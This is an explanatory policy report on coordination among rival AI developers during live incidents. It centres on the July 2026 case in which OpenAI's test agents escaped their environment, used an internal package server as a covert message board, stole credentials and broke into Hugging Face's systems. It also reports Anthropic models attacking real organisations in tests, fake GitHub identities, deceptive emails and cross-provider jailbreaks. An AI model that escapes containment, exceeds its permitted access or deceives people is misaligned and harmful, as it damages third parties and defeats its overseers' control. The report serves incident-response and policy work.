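# How competing AI companies can coordinate during a live AI incident

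## What competing AI companies would need to coordinate, and how fast

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. They compete for customers, staff and investment, but some hire the same outside firms to test their models, and the same criminals and state hackers try to misuse their products. When something goes wrong at one company, the same cause may already be affecting another, and a competitor may have a log entry or control an account that would help stop it.

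An active incident is an AI failure, misuse campaign or attack that is still causing or threatening harm and that nobody has contained. The source company is the one whose model, account or system the incident comes from. A peer company is another AI developer that may be exposed to the same failure or able to help stop it. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets. OpenAI, which traced the intrusion to its own models (OpenAI, 2026), was the source company. Other developers that ran similar tests were peer companies.

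### Sharing, reporting and response

Three terms recur in discussions of AI incidents, and people often swap one for another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compares them on four dimensions:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
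|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set window | Real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and remediation |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators, oversight bodies | Internal teams, affected parties |

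Information sharing is the continuing, voluntary exchange of safety and security knowledge, not prompted by any particular event. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it while it is still happening. Incident reporting means notifying an authority that a qualifying incident has happened, usually because a law requires it. For example, a developer shares information when it tells its rivals in March about a new way of slipping instructions past a model's safeguards. When a criminal group uses the technique in June, the developer's engineers respond by spending the night closing accounts. The developer reports the incident when it files a notice with a state regulator the following week.

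A timely report may not help anyone contain an incident, and the Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond. An incident may also require quick work by several companies without triggering a report. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for policymakers, judged that the July 2026 intrusion probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York.

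The Frontier Model Forum's response column gives rival developers no clear role. The Forum expects the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams to lead, and they may get help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies. The list omits competitors, although one exposed to the same flaw could count as an affected party. In slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST two days later, the Forum replaced "depends on context" with "bi-directional / multi-directional". The later wording better fits an incident that affects several companies, because the source company needs answers from its peers as much as they need its warning.

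### Incidents that one company cannot contain alone

The most novel case is when a model's agents act inside another firm's systems. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) The model's developer can switch it off, but does not control the other firm's servers and may not know what the agents left there. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 actions against real people and organisations that the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models, documented during its tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The Institute had to work with GitHub to remove what the models had left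 behind and notify the users they had contacted.

AI companies have a stake in a competitor's incident because they may be making the same mistake at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic both used a testing firm called Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the fictional target company had the same name as a real website and the test machine was mistakenly given internet access, so the model attacked the real company. OpenAI disclosed a nearly identical case five days later. A company that hears of a competitor's failure in the first hours can search its own test logs for the same pattern, stop similar tests until it knows whether it is affected, and revoke any of its credentials that the agents have picked up.

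A flaw may also affect several companies' models at once. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two jailbreaks, ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules. One of them worked with exactly the same syntax on services that included ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. No single company could fix that, and a company that patched its own model and announced the fix early would show attackers what still worked elsewhere. The Center acted as a coordinator, a neutral body that passes information between parties who may not know or trust each other. In the first hours, a peer company can test the jailbreak on its own models, search its logs for earlier use, block the accounts responsible, and say nothing publicly until the other companies have fixed their models too.

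Misuse campaigns that span several AI providers are harder to detect because each provider sees only its own part. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had confirmed an actor it disrupted was the same one Anthropic had recently flagged. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest example, a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a smaller model from another provider suggested replies for hired workers to send, and a third model made the pictures. Within any one conversation, the instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play.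 Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other labs.

In such a case, a company usually shares an indicator, a technical trace such as a host name, an account or a leaked credential that helps others recognise the same activity. Within hours, peers can check it against their own customers, block the accounts they find and revoke stolen keys. If the first company bans the culprits and tells nobody, they may simply move to another company's models. Anthropic saw this happen with distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The Chinese developer Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model after its safeguards degraded the results, then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model because its staff judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that by September 2026 US security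 agencies were warning of distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Stolen model weights are a different problem because nobody can undo the theft. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds the file can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Heavy compression can make the transfer much faster, so it may finish before anyone notices. If an intruder copies a model through the login of a contractor who also works for two competitors, those competitors can revoke the contractor's credentials and check their own networks for transfers to the addresses that received the stolen file. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop AI and also rent out computing power, could also check whether the stolen model is running on their machines.

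That example is invented, but attackers do use one method against companies across the industry. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI vendor's automated test environment into revealing its keys to several providers' models. A follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which is less valuable than the model's weights, and every attempt to get that access failed. Still, the first few companies attacked had indicators of the attack that the rest could have used by the second day.

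### From passing on a fact to a joint halt

These responses differ in how much the companies have to agree with one another. In ascending order:

1. Passing on a fact, such as a warning or a set of indicators.
2. Searching one's own logs for the same activity and telling the source company the result.
3. Revoking credentials and blocking accounts under one's own control.
4. Stopping a similar test of one's own.
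5. Lending staff or models to another company.
6. Agreeing a joint halt, in which two or more companies stop a test, a release or a service for a time.

Companies already do the least demanding of these. OpenAI shared indicators with industry partners after it disabled accounts that Russian speakers had used to develop malware. Even a brief disclosure can prompt another company to search its own records. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began a review that eventually covered 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It used an automated scan to select 9.2 million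 for Claude to review, and found no further case as serious. Few outside bodies could do a search of that size on a company's behalf, so the second item on the list falls to the peer company itself.

Revoking a credential takes little effort once the right people know about it. The programmer Willison (2026), drawing on a talk by OpenAI, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, because the attacker had used them. The two companies' security teams had been working on the same incident separately. Stopping a test is more disruptive because it delays research and perhaps a release, but a company can still make that decision alone. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its review began.

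Two companies need an arrangement before one can help the other, and helping may let one see into the other's systems. The need for help can be urgent. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender pasting in attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program for security work. If a provider had opened such access on the first day, the responders would have had more tools to choose from, but they would also have had to send attack data and live credentials to an outside company.

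A joint halt is the only item on the list that consists entirely of an agreement, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of July 2026 describes one. It also raises the most serious antitrust concern, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce or sell, and a promise to stop together can resemble one. Companies that receive the same indicators and decide separately whom to block are doing the third item, but if they all promise to refuse the same customer, they come close to the sixth.

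### Why hours matter

Anthropic's account of eight months of misuse includes breaches that attackers completed in two to three hours. In one, an intruder used a stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic selected these cases as the most notable it had found, so they represent the fast end of the range rather than the average attack, but a company would most want help with cases like these.

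Accidents can unfold as quickly. In one of Anthropic's test incidents, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

Indicators also go stale. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracked had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. If a legal department takes a week to clear a list of accounts or file signatures, the list may no longer match anything the attackers are using.

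An incident can unfold over a weekend, outside companies' office hours. Anthropic identified its three incidents by Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, in a campaign of tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

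## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. For a week after the break-in ended, the two companies investigated separately. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Nearly everything known about who told whom comes from the companies. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July and a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. OpenAI published a short disclosure on 21 July and a technical report on 26 August. OpenAI also asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that ended before the companies first spoke to each other.

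| Date (2026) | What happened | Outsiders the company says it told |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI gets an alert about agents in a hacking test and lets the test run on | None mentioned |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server | None mentioned |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in the server's software | JFrog, the software's maker |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | None mentioned |
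| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off | None mentioned |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public, and law enforcement by this date |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks whether the breach affects its own data | Hugging Face, as one of its customers |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets a third alert and begins stopping the test | None mentioned |
| 20 July | The companies match their evidence | Hugging Face |
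| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | The public |

### OpenAI's warnings before the intrusion

According to OpenAI's technical report, the first alert came on a Saturday two weeks before the break-in, when a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They found that the agents were using a package server, a machine from which test computers download software, as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. About a month earlier, around 26 May, an internal team had noticed an agent using the message board, as well as internet access that the rules did not allow.

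The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic knocked the package server offline late on 4 July. Responders investigated the resulting alert on 5 July and found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The company told JFrog about the flaw the next day and resumed the tests the day after that. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, having used a different flaw that the fixes of 5 and 6 July did not block. They got into Hugging Face three days later.

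Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It also writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The responders had identified the board on 27 June, so the information seems to have been lost between them and their leaders. A channel to other companies would not have fixed that, because the people who would have used it did not have all the information.

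Still, by 5 July OpenAI knew enough to warn other developers that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal server. Anyone running the same benchmark might have wanted to check their own servers. OpenAI mentions telling only JFrog. It may also have been able to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face access tokens they found exposed on the internet on 13 and 26 May, and had created a repository there on 26 May. OpenAI does not say when its staff learned of this, and it has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July break-in.

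### Ten days without a match

According to OpenAI, the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face dates the agents' last action to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, which makes the intrusion about 58 hours long. Hugging Face's timeline starts two days earlier because it includes the agents' preparations on a machine outside both companies. By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

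Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the attack. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the 27 July reconstruction, explains that the alerts did not get a high enough priority, so nobody connected them while the attack was running. The security team eventually cut the agents' network access on 13 July.

Three days later, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in. It did not know which model the agents ran on, and thought it could be either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. It had informed law enforcement, and it recommended that users replace their access tokens as a precaution. The notice contained no host names, account names or other indicators that readers could check against their own logs.

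OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, Friday 17 July, but only as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. By then OpenAI had dealt with two alerts about agents misbehaving in a hacking test, and Hugging Face had just described an attacker that appeared to use software built for security research. Nothing in either company's account suggests that anyone at OpenAI was yet asking whether OpenAI might have caused the breach.

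The third alert, at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, was about unusual requests for access within OpenAI's research systems. At first, nothing tied it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores credentials and gained full control of a machine in its cloud.

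According to the technical report, the agents' actions on OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alert. OpenAI says that those actions were not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise, and that it found the connection only on 20 July, after investigating further and calling Hugging Face. Its disclosure of 21 July is less clear. Directly after describing how the models got into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which a reader could easily take to mean that OpenAI had detected the break-in.

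The match came seven days after the intrusion ended, four days after Hugging Face's notice and three days after the companies first spoke. OpenAI went public a day later, 24 days after its first alert. Most of that delay came before the match, while each company had part of the evidence.

### How the evidence matched

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders were reviewing files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI asked to have revoked, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

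This suggested, but did not prove, that the companies were investigating the same incident. Some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, so two unrelated intruders could have found the same key. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found both the host name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. The host name led to a machine that OpenAI ran, and the agents had been storing their tools and stolen data in the account. It would be hard to explain all three matches as coincidence.

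| Trace | When OpenAI had it | When Hugging Face had it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen Hugging Face credentials | On its servers from 11 July; staff found copies in the outside account on 20 July | Identified and replaced by 16 July |
| Host name of OpenAI's package server | From the start, as its owner | By 20 July, possibly by 16 July |
| The Organization 1 account | Identified after the alert of 19 July | By 20 July, possibly by 16 July |

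Hugging Face's two publications establish the date only for the credentials. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also said it had analysed a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and extracted indicators, but did not specify which ones.

Hugging Face's reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), helps narrow down the other two. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the reconstruction's summary, which puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved the logs of these actions from the outside machine that the agents had used as their base. The two counts are so close that Hugging Face was probably working from the same logs on 16 July. If so, it may already have had the host name and the account name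 in its files.

Hugging Face may have had the host name in its logs without being able to read it, because the agents had scrambled much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found after reproducing the agents' key. The published material does not show when an analyst first saw the host name, because Hugging Face removed or generalised such details, as it notes in the replay that accompanies its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. On 16 July, Hugging Face said it did not know which model was behind the attack, which suggests that nobody had yet recognised an OpenAI machine in the logs. This is weak evidence, because a careful investigator who saw the name might still have wondered whether an intruder had hijacked OpenAI's server.

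### What an earlier check could have changed

The first realistic chance to connect the two investigations was Friday 17 July. The companies were in contact, and Hugging Face had already extracted indicators. It could have answered OpenAI's question with a list of the host names and accounts it had seen. If the list included the package server, OpenAI could have connected the investigations just by recognising the server as its own.

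The credentials would have taken more work, because OpenAI would have had to search its own servers for them. Agents had posted Hugging Face production credentials to the message board on 11 July, but OpenAI's staff had not found them yet. Instead of sending the credentials themselves, Hugging Face could have run each one through a hash function and sent OpenAI the resulting short codes. If a credential is long and random, nobody can practically recover it from its code. OpenAI could then have hashed every credential on its servers and looked for matching codes.

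The choice of target was also a clue. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. An attacker who breaks into a large platform and takes the answers to a test is quite likely to be a model taking that test. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets", and the company didn't disclose the apparent link to the benchmarks until 27 July. If it had privately asked the companies that used those benchmarks whether any of their tests had gone wrong, someone at OpenAI might have remembered the incident of 5 July.

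None of this would have protected Hugging Face, because the agents had been gone for four days by 17 July. OpenAI would have benefited most. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had learned on 17 July what its agents had done and stopped the tests then, it would probably have prevented this. Hugging Face would have learned three days sooner that the intruder was a runaway test rather than a criminal group offering Hugging Face's credentials for sale. It could also have asked OpenAI for the agents' records while it was still decoding their traffic.

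With an earlier match, OpenAI might also have notified other organisations sooner. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was still notifying the services' owners. It has seen no evidence of wider harm to those services.

Both companies had evidence of the break-in while it was happening, but they could not have compared it in time to interrupt the attack because neither had opened an investigation. The message board on OpenAI's server held stolen Hugging Face credentials from 05:04 UTC on 11 July, eleven hours before an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI did not know that its agents had left the test environment, and Hugging Face had not pieced together its alerts.

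A one-way warning from OpenAI to Hugging Face would have had a better chance of working. On the morning of 10 July, an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face tokens to the message board, 19 hours before the first theft of secrets. If OpenAI had been scanning its servers for other companies' credentials and reporting what it found, Hugging Face could have cancelled those tokens before the agents used them to get in. Cancelling them might only have slowed the agents, since they had found six other exposed tokens in May.

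OpenAI had the best chances to prevent the break-in. It could have stopped the test on 27 June or waited longer before resuming on 7 July. OpenAI estimates that the system it has since introduced to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI was judging its own system in hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do on 27 June. OpenAI has since written rules for when staff must pause a test.

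### The refused forensic requests

While the source of the attack was still unknown, the safety filters of commercial models were blocking Hugging Face's analysis of it. Hugging Face did not name the models in its notice, but noze reports that the reconstruction identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

One of OpenAI's competitors was therefore in a position to help with the response several days before anyone knew that OpenAI was the source. Anthropic's staff may not have known about it, because an automatic filter made the decision. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned, and that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

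Hugging Face turned instead to a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and used it to work out how the agents had scrambled their traffic, decode the hidden commands and build a tool for browsing the attack. It estimates that this took hours rather than the usual days, but doesn't say how much time it lost to the refusals. It saw an advantage in using this model, because the analysis didn't send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside its systems. The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

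The refusals may also have delayed the match. If the host name was in the scrambled part of the logs, any delay in decoding them also delayed identifying OpenAI. Neither company has said where in the logs the name appeared, so this is a guess.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program. The announcement came eight days after the intrusion ended and five days after Hugging Face had publicly described the refusals. By then, Hugging Face had extracted its indicators and mapped the stolen credentials without help. OpenAI said the access was meant to improve Hugging Face's defences, and it was still useful for that. The access did not affect the refusals that noze describes, which came from another company's models.

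### How the news reached other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led to others. It prompted a review in which Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations. The earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI then disclosed a similar case of its own from a test by Irregular, and Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot later made disclosures too.

These cases are easy to confuse, and OpenAI had to clarify its account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later described the incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. The companies had found similar failures in different tests, and a list of indicators from Hugging Face would not have revealed them. Anthropic needed to know what kind of failure had occurred at OpenAI so that it could search its own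 records for the same kind.

The companies told some outsiders privately before they published. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, and its disclosure the next day included a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. OpenAI also helped with Hugging Face's reconstruction before Hugging Face published it. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July and, by 21 July, about the flaw that let the agents out. All of these outsiders were victims, suppliers or partners in the investigation.

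There is no comparable evidence that anyone warned a competing AI developer. Neither OpenAI's disclosure nor its technical report mentions such a warning. Hugging Face does not seem to have warned OpenAI before its own notice, since OpenAI dates its first contact to the day after that notice and says it got in touch after learning of the incident. Security teams do talk informally, and a phone call may leave no public record. But Anthropic did not start its review until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which would be slow if it had been warned privately beforehand.

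Publishing quickly was useful, and OpenAI said it released preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. However, a public notice has to leave out details that attackers could use. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models had escaped through a flaw in third-party software, but it did not name the product, JFrog's package server Artifactory, until 28 July. During that week, a competitor running Artifactory in its own tests could not tell from OpenAI's statement that the warning applied to it.

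## The channels that exist now

By 20 July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence, OpenAI and five other large companies had belonged to an information-sharing agreement for almost 16 months. OpenAI's disclosure and technical report don't mention using it to warn the other five. Several government channels existed too, at least on paper, and the White House has added more since. In early December 2026 the formal channels looked like this:

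| Channel | Who takes part | What it carries | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large US companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | In use since 2025 |
| CISA's AI playbook | The US cyber agency and companies that volunteer | AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities | Published in 2025; the law behind such sharing is close to expiring |
| AI information-sharing center | Critical infrastructure and government | AI security threats | Apparently still a plan |
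| White House coordination group | AI developers and essential services | Software flaws found by AI | Set up in July 2026 |
| Federal incident notices | AI developers and US agencies | Breaches, runaway agents and near misses | Voluntary guidance out; process under design |
| US and UK testing institutes | Each institute and the developers it tests | Early models and test results | Operating |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance | Lessons from incidents | Draft |
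| US–China incident channel | The two governments | AI incidents | Announced in September 2026 |

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed the voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A member may send the others three kinds of information:

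- Vulnerabilities: flaws that undermine a frontier model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Members can pass on who the attackers may be, how they get in and what indicators they leave.
- Capabilities of concern: things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, hacking, or acting autonomously.

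A jailbreak that works on several companies' models clearly qualifies under the Forum's agreement, and so does a campaign to steal access to unreleased models. The July break-in fits less well because OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in JFrog's software, not in a model, and attacked Hugging Face's servers rather than anyone's frontier model. OpenAI could have reported the incident as a capability of concern, since the Forum's examples include hacking and autonomy. But that category seems to be meant for findings about what models can do, not for urgent requests that everyone check their package servers. OpenAI also could not have used the agreement to reach Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is not a member.

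The Frontier Model Forum also restricts what recipients may do with the information. Its May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, training models to be safer, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, conducting safety research, writing internal safety policy, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. A company that learned of a jailbreak that worked on a rival's model could test its own model against it, but could not mention it to a customer choosing between the two companies.

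The permitted uses include incident response, but the Forum describes this as strengthening response plans by "identifying threat-specific procedures and countermeasures in advance". On a strict reading, a member could use a rival's information to prepare for the next incident but not to handle the current one. The other permitted uses cover much of what this reading excludes. A company that receives a host name during an attack could search its logs for it as threat detection, and check its own servers for the flaw used in the attack as a vulnerability assessment. It is less certain that the company could block an account on a competitor's tip, although a lawyer might call that a safeguard. These are the Forum's summaries of the terms, and the agreement itself may settle the point.

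All nine uses concern what a recipient does alone. None covers two members lending each other staff, agreeing whom to block, or stopping a test together. The brief also does not include rival developers among those who help during a response. But it advises companies to build relationships with relevant outside parties before an incident, and a security team could reasonably read that as including its counterparts at other labs.

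The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions protocols and a secure technical system for confidential exchange. Nothing the Forum has published about its information-sharing agreement gives a response time, an on-call contact or a procedure for urgent messages, though it may have these privately. Since members share only when they choose to, even a fast system would not guarantee a warning.

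According to the same update, members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols in the first year. The Forum also used the material to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. These results are good evidence that members use the channel, but the Forum did not say how many items they had exchanged, how long the exchanges took, or whether any concerned an ongoing incident.

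The most specific examples date from the launch announcement. The Forum had arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. Competitors that can share information this way have at least some of the contacts they would need in an active incident, but they would have to work on the attacker's timetable rather than one set by the company that made the discovery.

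In February the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to build more channels with governments. Three months later it was still working on the expansion. It has since opened a framework on jailbreaks for public comment until 21 December 2026. A common way to describe jailbreaks could save time when one company has to explain to five others how serious a new jailbreak is. The Forum has also said it wants its sharing to work alongside any response mechanisms that emerge elsewhere, which suggests it does not expect to run the response itself.

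### Developers outside the Forum

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, or any start-up or smaller company. No Chinese developer belongs either. In 2025, the CERT Coordination Center described a jailbreak that worked on models from several companies. A warning about it sent only through the Forum would have reached the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, but an attacker could still have used the jailbreak on DeepSeek or Grok.

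There is a good reason to keep some of these companies out. Anthropic has accused Zhipu and Alibaba of distilling its models, and a distiller could use a list of suspicious accounts to learn which of its accounts to abandon. That reason doesn't apply to an American start-up with no connection to the attackers, which may need the channel more because it has fewer people watching its logs and fewer lawyers who can approve a call to a competitor.

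Some of the outsiders have made broader promises. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to "work toward information sharing", without saying what they would share, with whom or how soon. In the United States, seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, and eight more joined them that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Those commitments included sharing information about AI risks across the industry. A company could stay silent through an entire incident without clearly breaking either promise. The Forum's agreement, signed ten months after Seoul, covers fewer companies, but its terms are specific enough for a lawyer to apply.

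### What the companies shared about distillation

Distillation ought to suit the Forum's channel well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all members, and all three reported large Chinese distillation campaigns in early 2026. Each could see only the accounts on its own service. The campaigns lasted months, which left far more time for legal review than a break-in would.

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun working together and, according to people familiar with the matter, were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Two days later, a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD (2026) described the same effort as a plan the companies had announced. Later in the year, Just Security wrote that US companies were not collaborating at all to stop distillation.

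The best evidence of what happened comes from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, who testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June. According to Just Security, Meserole said that members had needed to be conservative under antitrust law "to even have a conversation about how to identify distillation", and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The prepared text, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), is milder and doesn't include these remarks. In it, Meserole asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and adds in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

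Most of these accounts are compatible. Bloomberg's sources spoke about detecting distillation, which Meserole agreed the companies had discussed. The Just Security article was about stopping it, which Meserole said they had not discussed. FDD's account, in which the sharing was still only a plan, is harder to reconcile with the others, but FDD was not describing its own work. Meserole was describing the Forum's own work on the record, so that testimony deserves the most weight. However, the Forum wanted clearer government guidance and so had some reason to emphasise how much the law was holding its members back.

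It is less clear whether the companies exchanged anything they could act on the same day. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, has suggested sharing account indicators, the networks that requests come from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. None of these appears in the accounts of what the companies exchanged. If members had to be careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, they were probably not sharing lists of live accounts. The evidence supports at most that, by June 2026, they had shared some information about how to recognise distillation but had not agreed on any joint action against it.

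Distillation continued. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Better sharing might not have prevented this, since a determined distiller might have found another way in. The companies' slowness in favourable conditions matters more for incident response. They had a common opponent and an existing agreement, and in April the Trump administration had promised to help companies coordinate. Two months after the press reported that they were working together, they still had not discussed what to do about the problem.

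A break-in might be easier to handle than distillation, because sharing the address of an attacker's server has little to do with competition. Companies that jointly refuse a distiller are protecting their revenue as well as national security, which makes their lawyers more cautious. In testimony to a Senate committee in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) recommended measures such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models, which would also help against threats other than distillation. If companies built such a system for distillation, they could later use it to share indicators from a break-in.

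### CISA's playbook and the planned sharing center

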